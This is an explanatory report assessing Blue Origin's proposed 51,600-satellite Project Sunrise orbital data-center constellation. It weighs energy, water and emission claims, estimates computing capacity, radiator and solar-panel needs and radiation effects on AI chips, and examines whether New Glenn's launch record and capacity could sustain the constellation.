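Computing in orbit would need no power from the grid and no cooling water, but it would not save energy. The chips would use about as much electricity as they do on the ground, and making and launching the satellites would take additional energy. An orbital data center would probably cause lower emissions than one on the ground running on natural gas or the average US grid, but higher emissions than one running on wind or solar power.

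### Blue Origin's argument

Blue Origin told the FCC that orbital data centers would spare power grids and water supplies, take up no land and displace no one. The company calls the result "low-carbon compute" but gives no estimate of the emissions.

The application doesn't make clear whether Project Sunrise would add to data centers on the ground or replace some of them. Blue Origin calls orbital computing a complement to ground sites in one passage, but in another it promises to ease the pressure on American communities by "shifting" computing into space. If customers buy orbital computing on top of everything the ground can supply, it won't reduce the power and water that data centers on the ground already use. Communities would get relief only if companies closed data centers or canceled planned ones. Companies are unlikely to do either while the shortage Blue Origin describes lasts.

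### Sunlight in orbit and on the ground

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square meter that faces the Sun. A panel in sunlight for 99% of the year would receive about 11,800 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per square meter.

A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit at 500 km spends about 5% of the year in Earth's shadow. Its eclipses all fall within a season of about 100 days, and a single one can last 23 minutes. Above roughly 1,400 km, a dawn-dusk satellite within Blue Origin's altitude range never enters the shadow. "Near-constant" is therefore a fair description of the sunlight in the orbits Blue Origin seems to have in mind. In less favorable orbits, the sunlit share can be as low as 60%, according to *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev 2026), an engineering analysis from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

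A panel in orbit receives about five times as much sunlight as a fixed, tilted panel at a good site in the Mojave Desert, which receives about 2,400 kWh per square meter a year. Google researchers Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) put the ratio at up to eight in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, but they compare orbit with a panel at mid-latitudes. A ratio of eight implies a site that receives about 1,475 kWh per square meter a year. That is typical of central France, which is a poor place to build a solar farm for a data center.

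Turyshev calculates that a satellite would need 5,640 square meters of solar panels to deliver one megawatt to its chips, so only 13% of the sunlight hitting the panels would reach the chips as electricity. The cells convert less than half of the light to electricity, wiring and voltage conversion lose 5% to 12% of that, and the spacecraft's own systems use some of the rest. Radiation and wear also reduce the panels' output by 5% to 25% over their life, so the satellite has to launch with more panel area than it needs when new.

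A desert solar farm also loses energy. If its panels convert 22% of the light, if heat, dust, wiring and aging reduce the electricity by a fifth, and if cooling and other overheads use a tenth of the rest, about 380 kWh per square meter reaches the computers each year.

| | Dawn-dusk orbit | Mojave Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight per square meter of panel per year | 11,800 kWh | 2,400 kWh |
| Electricity that reaches the computers | about 1,550 kWh | about 380 kWh |
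| Panel area per kilowatt of computing | 5.6 m² | 23 m² |

The advantage in orbit is therefore about fourfold once the losses are included. Some companies assume a larger one. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, reports that Starcloud envisages panels up to 4 km on a side, or 16 square kilometers, for a 5-gigawatt data center. At Turyshev's ratio, that much computing would need 28 square kilometers of panels.

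Steady sunlight is a more valuable advantage of orbit than extra sunlight per panel, which saves area and so matters little in a desert with cheap land. A ground data center running only on solar power needs batteries for the night and spare capacity for cloudy weeks, while a satellite in a high dawn-dusk orbit needs hardly any storage.

### How data centers on the ground use water

Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a data center cooled entirely this way would use about 1.5 liters for every kilowatt-hour of electricity. Google reported figures close to that in August 2025, saying that a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 milliliters of water, or about 1.1 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data center would use 9.6 billion liters a year, about as much as 85,000 Americans use at home.

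Data centers also use water indirectly, because coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate it for cooling and water also evaporates from hydroelectric reservoirs. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers consumed about 66 billion liters on site in 2023, while the power plants supplying them consumed about 800 billion. Even the combined amount is a small part of national water use. *The development of carbon-neutral data centres in space* put it at nearly 620 billion liters for 2019, or 0.14% of the US total. But a single large data center can strain the water supply of a dry county.

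Data centers on the ground can avoid most on-site water use with closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same liquid past the chips and releases its heat to the outside air through large radiators with fans. On hot days, operators also have to run chillers, which work like air conditioners and use one unit of electricity for every three to five units of heat they move. This adds 20% to 33% to the computers' own power demand.

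The extra electricity can cancel much of the water saving. If chillers raised electricity use by 20% all year, generating the extra power would consume about 0.9 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing at the average US rate for power plants, compared with the 1.1 liters saved on site. But fans alone are enough for much of the year in most climates, and wind and solar farms use almost no water. A closed-loop data center running on wind or solar power would come close to matching an orbital one on water use.

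Howson (2026) points out in *Why AI's environmental footprint won't disappear into orbit* that launching satellites also uses water. The amount is small compared with the water saved. Large launch pads spray roughly one to two million liters at liftoff to absorb heat and noise. A New Glenn carrying 35 tonnes of satellites, half of its advertised maximum, could launch nearly 0.9 megawatts of computing at 40 kg per kilowatt. Cooling those computers by evaporation on the ground would use about 8 million liters a year, so the launch would save as much water as it used within about three months. So Blue Origin's claim about water holds, though orbit has only a slight advantage over the best ground designs.

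### Energy use

An H100 chip uses as much electricity for a calculation in orbit as on the ground. A good ground data center uses about 10% more electricity for cooling and other overheads, but a satellite also has overheads, such as pumps, lasers and steering. Aili and colleagues assume the same 10% for both. Any electricity saving in daily operation would be a few percent at most.

Launch fuel alone would outweigh that. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) estimates that putting a 2-kilowatt satellite weighing only 10 kg into a 1,600 km orbit on SpaceX's Falcon 9 would take about 200 kg of kerosene, which contains 2,400 kWh of energy. The satellite would use 17,500 kWh a year, so the fuel contains about as much energy as it would use in seven weeks.

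But 5 kg per kilowatt is very light compared with Turyshev's estimate of 34 to 59 kg, which includes panels, batteries, radiators and the rest of the spacecraft. By that estimate, a 2-kilowatt satellite would weigh about 70 to 120 kg, and its share of the kerosene would contain 16,000 to 28,000 kWh. Launch fuel would then add between a fifth and a third to the energy the satellite uses over five years. Making the satellite and its propellants would add more, and each replacement would take the same energy to make and launch.

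However, the satellite would run on sunlight that no one else was using, while a gas power plant burns about two units of fuel for each unit of electricity. If only the fuel burned on Earth is counted, the heavier satellite would offset its launch in six to ten months compared with a data center on gas power.

### Demand on the grid

Blue Origin's strongest claim is that orbital computing would reduce demand on the power grid. Only the system's factories, launch sites and ground stations would draw grid power, however much energy it used in total.

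US data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average load of about 20 gigawatts, and Turyshev cites projections that the average will reach 37 to 66 gigawatts by 2028. He adds that developers are often constrained less by the amount of energy available in a year than by waits for grid connections, transmission lines, transformers and power plants that can run at times of peak demand. An orbital operator avoids those waits but has to wait for rockets and satellites instead. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, also treats orbit as a potential alternative to grids that cannot keep up with demand.

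Each gigawatt of computing in orbit would cover 2% to 6% of the projected growth between 2023 and 2028. Blue Origin could not help with that growth because it does not plan to start deploying even TeraWave until late 2027. Demand may still be rising afterward. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) cites a possible US requirement of more than 100 gigawatts by 2035. But by then utilities will have had years to add capacity, and developers who cannot wait are already installing gas turbines, or solar panels and batteries, at their own sites.

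### Emissions

The solar panels emit nothing while they run, so an orbital data center's carbon footprint comes almost entirely from making, launching and disposing of the hardware. Researchers divide those emissions by the electricity the computers use over their lifetime to get grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) per unit of electricity. CO2e counts other greenhouse gases by their warming effect.

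Ohs and colleagues at Saarland University in Germany built such a model in *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (2025). For a five-year mission, they estimated the power supply's footprint at 66 grams per kilowatt-hour with launch on Falcon 9 and 52 grams on Starship, SpaceX's larger rocket. The same equipment on the ground, running on solar panels and batteries, comes to 34 grams. An uncorrected version of the study had a much larger gap, and Scientific American repeated its conclusion that orbital emissions would be about ten times those on the ground.

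Batteries account for almost all of the orbital figure. Without them, Ohs and colleagues get 7.5 grams in orbit on Falcon 9 and 14 on the ground, because the orbital panels produce much more electricity. This favors Blue Origin, since a dawn-dusk satellite above about 1,400 km would need little storage, and the comparison with ground solar could reverse. The benefit is smaller at 500 km, where the battery has to last through the longest eclipse of the year unless the satellite slows its computers in the dark. That eclipse lasts 23 minutes in a dawn-dusk orbit and about 36 in an ordinary orbit at the same height.

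In *Orbital AI Computing*, Sarwar, Jiang and Chen (2026) applied the Saarland model to AI hardware launched on Falcon 9. They got 198 grams for a server with eight H100 chips and 266 for a small, low-power computer. These results are probably too high, because their launch and re-entry emissions match those in the uncorrected model. But the corrected model still assumes that the data center on the ground is off the grid, which Sarwar and colleagues identify as a flaw because nearly all existing data centers use grid power.

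That choice of comparison explains much of the public disagreement, because Starcloud and its critics differ mainly over what orbital data centers would replace. Starcloud estimates that an orbital data center could have a tenth of the emissions of one powered by gas generators. Gas power emits about 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, so Starcloud's estimate implies about 50 grams in orbit, nearly the same as the corrected Saarland result for Starship.

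The same issue undermines an analysis by the Carbon Trust, a British climate consultancy. It estimates that a 5-gigawatt orbital data center would take 2,000 Starship launches and cause 7 million tonnes of emissions, while running the same computers on the US grid would cause 13.5 million tonnes a year. On those figures, avoiding the grid would offset the launch emissions in about six months, yet the consultancy concludes that this would take longer than the one to three years that an AI chip lasts. Its conclusion holds only where grid power is close to carbon-free, as in the Nordic countries.

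Launches cause only part of the footprint, and researchers disagree about how much. Aili and colleagues modeled satellites that each carry three ordinary servers and launch on Falcon 9. Making the servers caused 54% of the one-time emissions, making the satellites 36%, and launching them 10%. Over its lifetime, the orbital system did better than a ground data center on a grid that emits 380 grams per kilowatt-hour and slightly worse than one on renewable power. Aili and colleagues call this a best case because no one has shown that such servers would last for years in space.

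Carbone 4's *Are space-based data centers a key to decarbonizing the digital sector?* reports a much larger launch share. The French consultancy did the study for ASCEND, a European Commission project led by the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space. It attributed more than 70% of the footprint to reaching orbit, including making the rockets and propellants, and found that a significant carbon saving would require a launcher that emits a tenth as much per kilogram. The study left out the warming effects of exhaust in the upper atmosphere, where rockets also release soot and burning satellites leave metals. It also did not count any extra computing people might use because orbital capacity was available.

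None of these studies models New Glenn, which burns liquefied natural gas in its first stage and hydrogen in its second. Hydrogen produces no carbon dioxide when it burns, but manufacturers usually make it from natural gas, in a process that releases carbon dioxide. The satellites' lifespan could matter as much as the rocket. If radiation or outdated chips forced Blue Origin to replace a satellite after three years instead of five, the emissions from building and launching it would be about two-thirds higher per unit of computing.

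Blue Origin could answer part of this question by publishing the satellites' mass, power and expected life. Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, wants the federal government to review all the orbital data-center proposals together before the FCC licenses any of them. Such a review would compare the proposals with alternatives, which could include building clean power for data centers on the ground.

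## How much computing could 51,600 satellites provide?

Blue Origin has not published a figure for Project Sunrise's computing power. If each satellite supplied its chips with 10 kilowatts, the full constellation would have about half the power of the largest AI data center now operating. At 100 kilowatts per satellite, roughly what one modern AI rack uses, it would have more than five times that data center's power. The constellation's usable computing power would fall as chips failed, because no one could replace them.

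The trade publication Capacity (2026) noted within days of the filing that Blue Origin had revealed little about the satellites' power, and news outlets had reported no figure for it by early December.

Other companies have since shared a few details of what they would put in orbit. Reuters' *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026) reports that Google has booked a New Glenn rocket for early 2029 to launch several of its own computing satellites, each with about as much capacity as a rack of servers. On December 1, Nvidia introduced a version of its Vera Rubin AI hardware redesigned for space with SpaceX, according to Jewett's *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (2026). Nvidia invested in Blue Origin the same month and could become a supplier, but neither announcement concerns Project Sunrise.

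### Total power

Because the satellites' chips are unknown, the best available measure of their computing capacity is IT power, the electricity that reaches the computers. Existing satellites suggest a range. Starcloud's first satellite weighs 60 kg and carries one H100 chip, which draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the much larger solar panels on each of SpaceX's Starlink V2 mini satellites produce about 28 kilowatts. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, Van Berkel (2026) estimates 40 kilowatts for the same satellite because he assumes more efficient solar cells, and he expects 100 kilowatts from the larger V3.

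Each row below assumes that Blue Origin builds all 51,600 satellites at the power shown. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data center, had 946 megawatts of IT power in September.

| Assumed IT power per satellite | Comparable hardware | Total | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
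| 0.7 kW | One H100 | 0.04 GW | 4% |
| 10 kW | A server with eight H100s | 0.52 GW | 55% |
| 28 kW | The estimated output of a Starlink V2 mini's panels | 1.44 GW | 153% |
| 100 kW | Most of a modern AI rack | 5.16 GW | 545% |

If each satellite had 100 kilowatts of power, Blue Origin would need about 9,500 of them, nearly as many as Starlink had in March 2026, to match Colossus 2. At 10 kilowatts each, it would need about 95,000, far more than the 51,600 it has asked to launch.

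A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips uses about 120 kilowatts, so a 100-kilowatt satellite could run about 60 chips. The full constellation would then have about 3.1 million. At 10 kilowatts, each satellite could run six, for a total of about 310,000.

The size of each satellite also affects what it can do alone. A trained trillion-parameter model needs the memory of about 13 H100s, so two satellites with eight H100s each would have to split the model and exchange data for every token they generate. A 100-kilowatt satellite could hold several copies. Colossus 2 would still be much better for training a large model than a constellation with the same total power, because fast cables connect its chips.

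### Solar panels

In orbit, solar cells that convert 30% of sunlight into electricity produce about 408 watts per square meter. A 100-kilowatt satellite would need at least 245 square meters of panels, slightly less than the area of a tennis court, and would generate about as much power as the International Space Station.

The real area would be larger. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume that cells convert 22% of the light and cover 90% of the panel, which raises it to about 370 square meters. Turyshev's ratio, which also includes the other losses, gives 564 square meters. The full constellation would have between 13 and 29 square kilometers of panels. A 10-kilowatt satellite would need a tenth as much area as a 100-kilowatt one, or 25 to 56 square meters.

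### Radiators

The satellite would have to radiate away almost all of this power as heat. The amount that each square meter of surface gives off depends on its temperature:

heat per square meter = *ε* × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × *T*⁴

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, and *ε* is the emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the surface radiates. A good radiator coating has an emissivity of about 0.9. At 300 kelvins, or 27 °C, it gives off 413 watts per square meter. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so it sheds about 830 watts per square meter of panel. A satellite would need about 120 square meters of radiator to shed 100 kilowatts.

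The radiator also absorbs heat. Even if the satellite keeps it edge-on to both the Sun and Earth, infrared radiation from Earth adds about 110 watts per square meter of panel at 500 km, and about half that at 1,800 km. If one side instead faced the Sun and absorbed 20% of the sunlight, the radiator area needed at 300 kelvins would rise to about 225 square meters.

A hotter radiator can be much smaller because the heat it gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature:

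| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square meter of panel | Area for 100 kW | Area with Earth's heat at 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 830 W | 121 m² | 140 m² |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 1,210 W | 83 m² | 91 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 1,530 W | 65 m² | 70 m² |
| 370 K (97 °C) | 1,910 W | 52 m² | 56 m² |

Van Berkel uses a radiator temperature of 370 kelvins (97 °C), citing a claim by Elon Musk that AI chips are designed to operate at that temperature. But the chips would have to be hotter than the radiator, because the temperature drops as heat crosses the chip's packaging, the circuit board and the pipes or metal straps that lead to the radiator. If the chips could run at 90 °C and the total drop were 33 degrees, the radiator would be at 57 °C and the satellite would need about 90 square meters of radiator. Hotter chips would allow a smaller radiator, but they would wear out faster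 and waste more power.

A Chinese experiment showed that heat can limit how much computing a satellite does. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes BUPT-1, a small satellite from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications that carried two AI computers and two Raspberry Pi hobbyist boards at about 490 km. With one AI computer working at full load, the satellite's surface took about nine hours to reach its 30 °C limit. With both working, it took about 40 minutes. The system stopped one computer's task ten minutes later and switched off the other after about 110 minutes.

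BUPT-1 is only about 20 by 20 by 30 cm, and it used its own body as a radiator. Blue Origin could avoid the cooling problem by giving each satellite a radiator that can handle its full load. But the BUPT-1 result shows why a satellite's computing capacity shouldn't be judged by its chips alone, since the same chips can do very different amounts of work depending on the cooling.

Li and colleagues also tested software that saves a task's progress and resumes it after a shutdown. It finished most requests in orbit, while ordinary software finished none, but it used 4% to 10% more energy in normal operation.

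### How radiation harms chips

Fast charged particles from the Sun, deep space and belts around Earth constantly pass through satellites. Some of the damage builds up over years. The particles knock electrons loose inside a chip and leave charge trapped in its insulating layers. This changes the voltage at which the transistors switch, until some leak current or stop working. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads, and a few hundred rads at once can kill a person.

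A single particle can also cause an immediate fault, such as flipping a bit in memory from 0 to 1, crashing the computer, or triggering a short circuit that destroys the chip unless the satellite cuts the power quickly. Memory often stores extra bits that let it repair a flipped one. An error during a calculation is harder to catch, because the chip keeps running with the wrong number. Engineers call this silent data corruption. It might spoil one chatbot answer, but in training, the wrong number could spread to every copy of the model when the satellites combine their results.

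Radiation-hardened chips resist these faults but are several generations behind the best AI chips, so Van Berkel rules them out for affordable orbital computing. Blue Origin could still use hardened chips to steer each satellite and ordinary ones to run customers' work.

A satellite's radiation dose depends heavily on its altitude. Earth's magnetic field traps energetic protons in the inner Van Allen belt, which is strongest a few thousand kilometers up. A satellite at 500 km encounters most of these protons over South America and the South Atlantic, where the belt comes closest to the ground. At 1,800 km, a satellite passes through the lower part of the belt on every orbit, and its dose behind the same shielding can be tens of times higher. Satellites in near-polar orbits also encounter more particles from the Sun and deep space, because the magnetic field gives less protection near the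 poles.

Blue Origin would have to balance more sunlight against more radiation, because chips in the high orbits that avoid Earth's shadow would receive a much higher dose than chips at 500 km.

### Google's radiation tests

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested Trillium, one of Google's AI chips, in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. During the exposure, the chip sat in a standard server and ran memory tests, calculations and a working AI model. Google's example design places a cluster of 81 satellites at an average altitude of 650 km. They estimated that chips in this orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, would receive 150 rads of radiation a year, or 750 over a five-year mission.

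The chip's high-bandwidth memory was the part most sensitive to accumulated dose and began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, nearly three times the five-year estimate. All the other tests kept working up to 15,000 rads, 20 times the estimate, on the one chip that received that much. No chip failed permanently from accumulated dose.

Temporary errors were more common. The last column below converts the measured rates to time in orbit at 150 rads a year:

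| Error | Average dose per error | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption in one AI chip | 14–20 rads | 5–7 weeks |
| Memory error that the chip detects but cannot correct | 44 rads | 3.5 months |
| Crash of one AI chip | 5,000 rads | 33 years |
| Server crash caused by its main memory | 400 rads | 2.7 years |
| Server crash caused by its main processor | 450 rads | 3 years |

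Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a chip answering one request per second would corrupt about one result in 3 million. They consider this probably acceptable for inference but want more research on training. At the same rate, a satellite with 60 chips would have a silent error about every 17 hours, and a training run on 10,000 chips would have one about every six minutes.

These results are good evidence that an ordinary AI chip can survive for five years in a low, well-shielded orbit. They are weaker evidence for Blue Origin's higher orbits. If the dose there were 20 times as high, the memory would absorb 2,000 rads in eight months, and the five-year total would equal the highest dose Google tested. Each chip would also have a silent error about every two days. More shielding would help, but 10 mm of aluminum already weighs 27 kg per square meter, and the most energetic protons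 can pass through it.

The test also used only protons. Cosmic rays include heavier particles, which are rarer but leave much more charge along their path and are more likely to cause a destructive short circuit. Other companies' chips could behave differently, so Blue Origin would need to test whichever chip it chose.

### Results from orbit

On October 1, 2026, Google launched four of its AI chips on a prototype satellite that it built with the satellite company Planet (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). The prototype will test how the chips handle radiation and extreme temperatures. In November, Reuters reported that Google had made contact with the satellite and that it was operating as expected. That is encouraging, but a few weeks of normal operation cannot show whether the chips will last five years.

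Starcloud used its H100 to train NanoGPT, a very small language model, and to run a version of Google's Gemini. But another Nvidia chip, an A6000, failed during launch, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation*. Launch vibration can break solder joints and connectors, so a satellite could lose some of its capacity before it starts work.

Li and colleagues observed no radiation errors during several months of running smaller computers on the BUPT-1 satellite, though overheating stopped tasks twice. They conclude that heat and power matter more than radiation in low orbit in the near term. That may be true at BUPT-1's altitude of 490 km, but their result doesn't show whether it holds in Blue Origin's higher orbits.

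*Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports on an Nvidia Jetson, a small AI computer, that spent a year in low Earth orbit. Its operators checked every stored file after six and twelve months and found no corruption. They also saw no sign of radiation errors in its calculations, but they did not test for them. The storage drive had been on for only about 45 hours. At the error rate Google measured, a chip would run about 1,000 hours between silent errors, so seeing none in such a short time is weak evidence.

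### Computing without repair

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that the simplest way to deal with failed chips in orbit is to launch spares. No company has operated large AI chips in space for long enough to know how many spares it would need.

If 5% of the working chips on each satellite failed every year, 77% would still work after five years. That share would fall to 70% if 2% of the satellites also failed completely each year, for example because of a coolant leak or a broken power converter. A constellation that started with 5.16 gigawatts of computing would then have 3.6 gigawatts left. If Blue Origin replaced each satellite after five years on a rolling schedule, the constellation would average about 4.3 gigawatts.

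Spare chips could replace failed ones. At a 5% annual failure rate, a satellite would need to launch with 29% more chips than it could run at once to stay at full capacity for five years. The spares would need no extra solar panels or radiators if they stayed off until needed, but they would add cost and weight. Some chip failures might not matter, because solar panels also wear out, and an aging satellite without surplus panel area could not power all its original chips.

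The losses would be much larger if the chips ran in fixed groups and one failure disabled the whole group. In a group of eight, the chance that all eight chips still worked after five years would be only 13%, so the satellite would lose most of its capacity even though 77% of its chips still worked. To avoid this, Blue Origin would need connections and software that let any working chip replace a failed one.

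Protection against silent errors would also use some of the capacity. A satellite could run every calculation twice and compare the results, but that would halve its output. For most chatbot requests, Google's error rate is probably low enough to make this unnecessary. Blue Origin could run calculations twice only for customers who need it, or use tests that take less computing but catch only some errors.

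Even chips that never failed would become outdated. The owner of a ground data center can install new chips and keep the building, power supply and cooling system, but Blue Origin would have to launch a new satellite.

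## Could Blue Origin launch 51,600 satellites?

Blue Origin would need about five New Glenn launches a week to keep 51,600 one-tonne satellites in orbit, and far more if the satellites were heavier. The rocket has flown only three times since January 2025, and its license allows 12 launches a year from Cape Canaveral. At 12 launches a year, Blue Origin could keep at most about 2,400 one-tonne satellites working at once, even if every launch carried them.

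### New Glenn's record

New Glenn is 98 meters tall and has two stages. The first stage, or booster, fires for about three minutes, separates, and lands on a ship in the Atlantic so that Blue Origin can use it again. The upper stage carries the payload to orbit and flies only once.

| Date | Event | Outcome | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 16, 2025 | First flight, carrying a prototype of Blue Origin's Blue Ring spacecraft | Reached its planned orbit | Lost during descent |
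| November 13, 2025 | Second flight, carrying NASA's two ESCAPADE Mars probes | Success | Landed |
| April 19, 2026 | Third flight, carrying AST SpaceMobile's BlueBird 7 | Left the satellite too low to operate | Flew for the second time and landed |
| May 28, 2026 | Engine test on the launch pad | Exploded | Destroyed |

On New Glenn's first flight, the booster's engines failed to restart for the descent, according to Ex Terra's *FAA Closes New Glenn Mishap Investigation*. Blue Origin recovered the next booster ten months later and flew it again in April.

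That third flight failed because one of the upper stage's two engines produced too little thrust during the second burn, and the satellite's own thrusters were too weak to make up the difference. Gizmodo reported that Blue Origin traced the fault to a problem involving the stage's extremely cold propellants. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the rocket, then cleared it to fly again on May 22.

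Six days later, another New Glenn exploded while Blue Origin was firing its engines with the rocket held down. The blast injured no one but badly damaged Launch Complex 36, the company's only orbital launch site. In Blue Origin's *GS1-3 Hotfire Updates* (2026), chief executive Dave Limp attributed the explosion to the main oxygen valve on one of the booster's seven engines. The company designed a small modification that it can fit to existing engines.

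Some expensive equipment survived, including the propellant tanks, one booster and three upper stages. Blue Origin also kept building and storing stages, so it could fly fairly often once the pad was ready. But the explosion destroyed the machine that carried the rocket to the pad and raised it upright. Blue Origin decided to use a crane instead, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets* (2026). The crane lifts the rocket into place, adds the payload on top, and moves away before launch. Limp expects this method to allow more frequent launches.

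Limp had promised another flight before the end of 2026, but by November the target had slipped to January 2027. Repairs had been slow, according to *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027* (Washenko, 2026). *New Glenn, ritorno al volo non prima del 22 gennaio 2027* (Galluccio, 2026) gives January 22 as the earliest date.

New rockets often fail, and three flights are too few to tell how reliable New Glenn will become. Blue Origin has shown that it can land and reuse a booster, but not yet that it can launch often.

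### How much the rocket could carry

Blue Origin advertises a payload of 45 tonnes to low Earth orbit, but that figure applies to the easiest orbits to reach. A rocket launched due east from Florida gains about 0.4 km per second from the Earth's rotation. Project Sunrise's near-polar orbits lean slightly westward, so the rocket would have to work against the rotation. Reaching one from California takes about 0.5 km per second more than an eastward launch from Florida. Climbing from an altitude of 200 km to 1,000 km takes roughly another 0.4 km per second.

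New Glenn's other advertised payloads allow a rough estimate of the loss. The rocket can carry 13.6 tonnes to geostationary transfer orbit, a long, stretched orbit that requires about 2.45 km per second more than low orbit. Fitting the standard rocket equation to the two figures gives:

payload in tonnes = 73 × e^(−*v* / 4.36) − 28

Here *v* is the extra speed and 4.36 is the speed of the upper stage's exhaust, both in km per second. The 28 tonnes are the mass of the empty upper stage, which also has to reach orbit. By this estimate, New Glenn could carry about 35 tonnes to a sun-synchronous orbit at 500 km, 31 tonnes at 1,000 km and 26 tonnes at 1,800 km. Blue Origin could recover some of the lost capacity by releasing the satellites lower and letting them climb with their own electric thrusters, as Starlink satellites do.

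The rocket has not yet carried anything close to these loads. Its heaviest payload with a published mass, BlueBird 7, weighed 6.1 tonnes. Amazon's first load of 48 satellites, planned for 2027, should weigh about 27 tonnes.

Blue Origin is also developing a larger version, New Glenn 9×4, with nine booster engines instead of seven and an advertised payload of more than 70 tonnes. If its payload fell by the same share as the current rocket's, it could carry about 48 tonnes to a sun-synchronous orbit at 1,000 km. The calculations below assume 40 tonnes per flight, which is optimistic for the current rocket but below the estimate for the larger one.

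Satellites could also fill the rocket before they reached its weight limit. New Glenn's nose cone holds roughly 450 cubic meters, or about 11 cubic meters for each of 40 satellites. At 40 kg per kilowatt of computing, a one-tonne satellite would have 25 kilowatts and need about 140 square meters of solar panels. Folded panels 3 cm thick would take up about 4 cubic meters, leaving enough room for the rest of the satellite. If the panels and their hinges were twice as thick, they would take up more than 8 cubic meters, and Blue Origin might have to launch fewer satellites at a time. Thin roll-up panels would ease this problem, and so would the wider nose cone planned for the 9×4.

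### Where and when it could launch

Vandenberg Space Force Base in California is better than Florida for launches into near-polar orbits, because a rocket can fly south over open ocean. Blue Origin plans to launch from Vandenberg but does not yet have a working pad there. A rocket leaving Cape Canaveral has to fly around southern Florida before turning toward its orbit, which uses extra propellant. SpaceX has flown such routes since 2020, and Google's New Glenn flight to a sun-synchronous orbit is also due to launch from Florida.

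The dawn-dusk orbits also restrict the time of day for launches. A rocket can reach one directly only when the Earth's rotation carries the launch site under the orbital plane, around dawn and around dusk. At a site where rockets have to fly south, only one of those times works. All of Project Sunrise's planes would face the same way, so every launch from such a site would need to leave at about the same time of day.

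That would be manageable at 258 launches a year, but 1,290 would require three or four launches within the same short period almost every day. Blue Origin could lengthen the period by releasing satellites into temporary orbits that slowly drift toward the right plane, though the satellites might take months to arrive.

### How many launches the constellation would take

The number of launches is the number of satellites times the mass of each, divided by the rocket's payload. The mass is unknown, so the table covers a range:

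| Mass per satellite | Satellites per launch | Launches for all 51,600 | Launches per year to deploy half in six years | Launches per year to replace every satellite after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | 40 | 1,290 | 108 | 258 |
| 2 tonnes | 20 | 2,580 | 215 | 516 |
| 5 tonnes | 8 | 6,450 | 538 | 1,290 |

Blue Origin has asked the FCC to waive the deployment deadlines for the constellation. The first would require the company to deploy half the satellites within six years, and meeting the second would require twice that launch rate.

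At 12 launches a year, Blue Origin would need about 108 years to launch 51,600 one-tonne satellites, or 538 years if they weighed five tonnes each. It would never complete the constellation at that rate, because the early satellites would wear out long before it launched the last ones. Amazon Leo similarly estimated that SpaceX's million satellites would take centuries to launch.

A better test is how many satellites the company could keep working. Once it has to replace old satellites as fast as it launches new ones, the constellation stops growing:

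satellites in orbit = launches per year × satellites per launch × years each satellite lasts

With a five-year life, this gives:

| Launches per year | One-tonne satellites | Five-tonne satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (the current license) | 2,400 | 480 |
| 104 (two a week) | 20,800 | 4,160 |
| 156 (three a week) | 31,200 | 6,240 |
| 258 (about five a week) | 51,600 | 10,320 |

Satellites that lasted ten years would double these numbers, though their chips would be badly outdated by the end.

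Making the satellites smaller would reduce the number of launches, but it would also reduce their computing power. At 40 kg per kilowatt, each gigawatt of computing weighs 40,000 tonnes and takes 1,000 launches, however Blue Origin divides it among satellites. Twelve launches a year could therefore sustain about 60 megawatts, or 6% of the IT power of Colossus 2. Three launches a week could sustain 780 megawatts, less than Colossus 2 has now. To sustain much more, Blue Origin would need lighter hardware, larger rockets or longer-lasting satellites.

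### Could New Glenn fly often enough?

The limit of 12 launches a year comes from New Glenn's FAA license for Cape Canaveral, and the FAA's *Blue Origin New Glenn* page still listed it in September 2026. Blue Origin can apply for a higher limit, and the FAA would review the effects on safety and the environment. In 2025 the agency approved an increase from 5 to 25 Starship launches a year at SpaceX's Texas site. Launches from Vandenberg would need separate approval.

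Blue Origin wants to fly several times a week by the end of the decade. To do so, it plans to add two launch and landing pads in Florida, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Blue Origin Announces $330M Upgrades to Rocket Facilities* (2026). The new building described in WFTV's *Blue Origin breaks ground on new payload processing facility at Cape Canaveral* (2026) suggests a slower pace, because workers there will prepare up to 16 commercial and national security missions a year. Blue Origin could prepare its own satellites elsewhere, but several flights a week would require much more capacity than this building adds.

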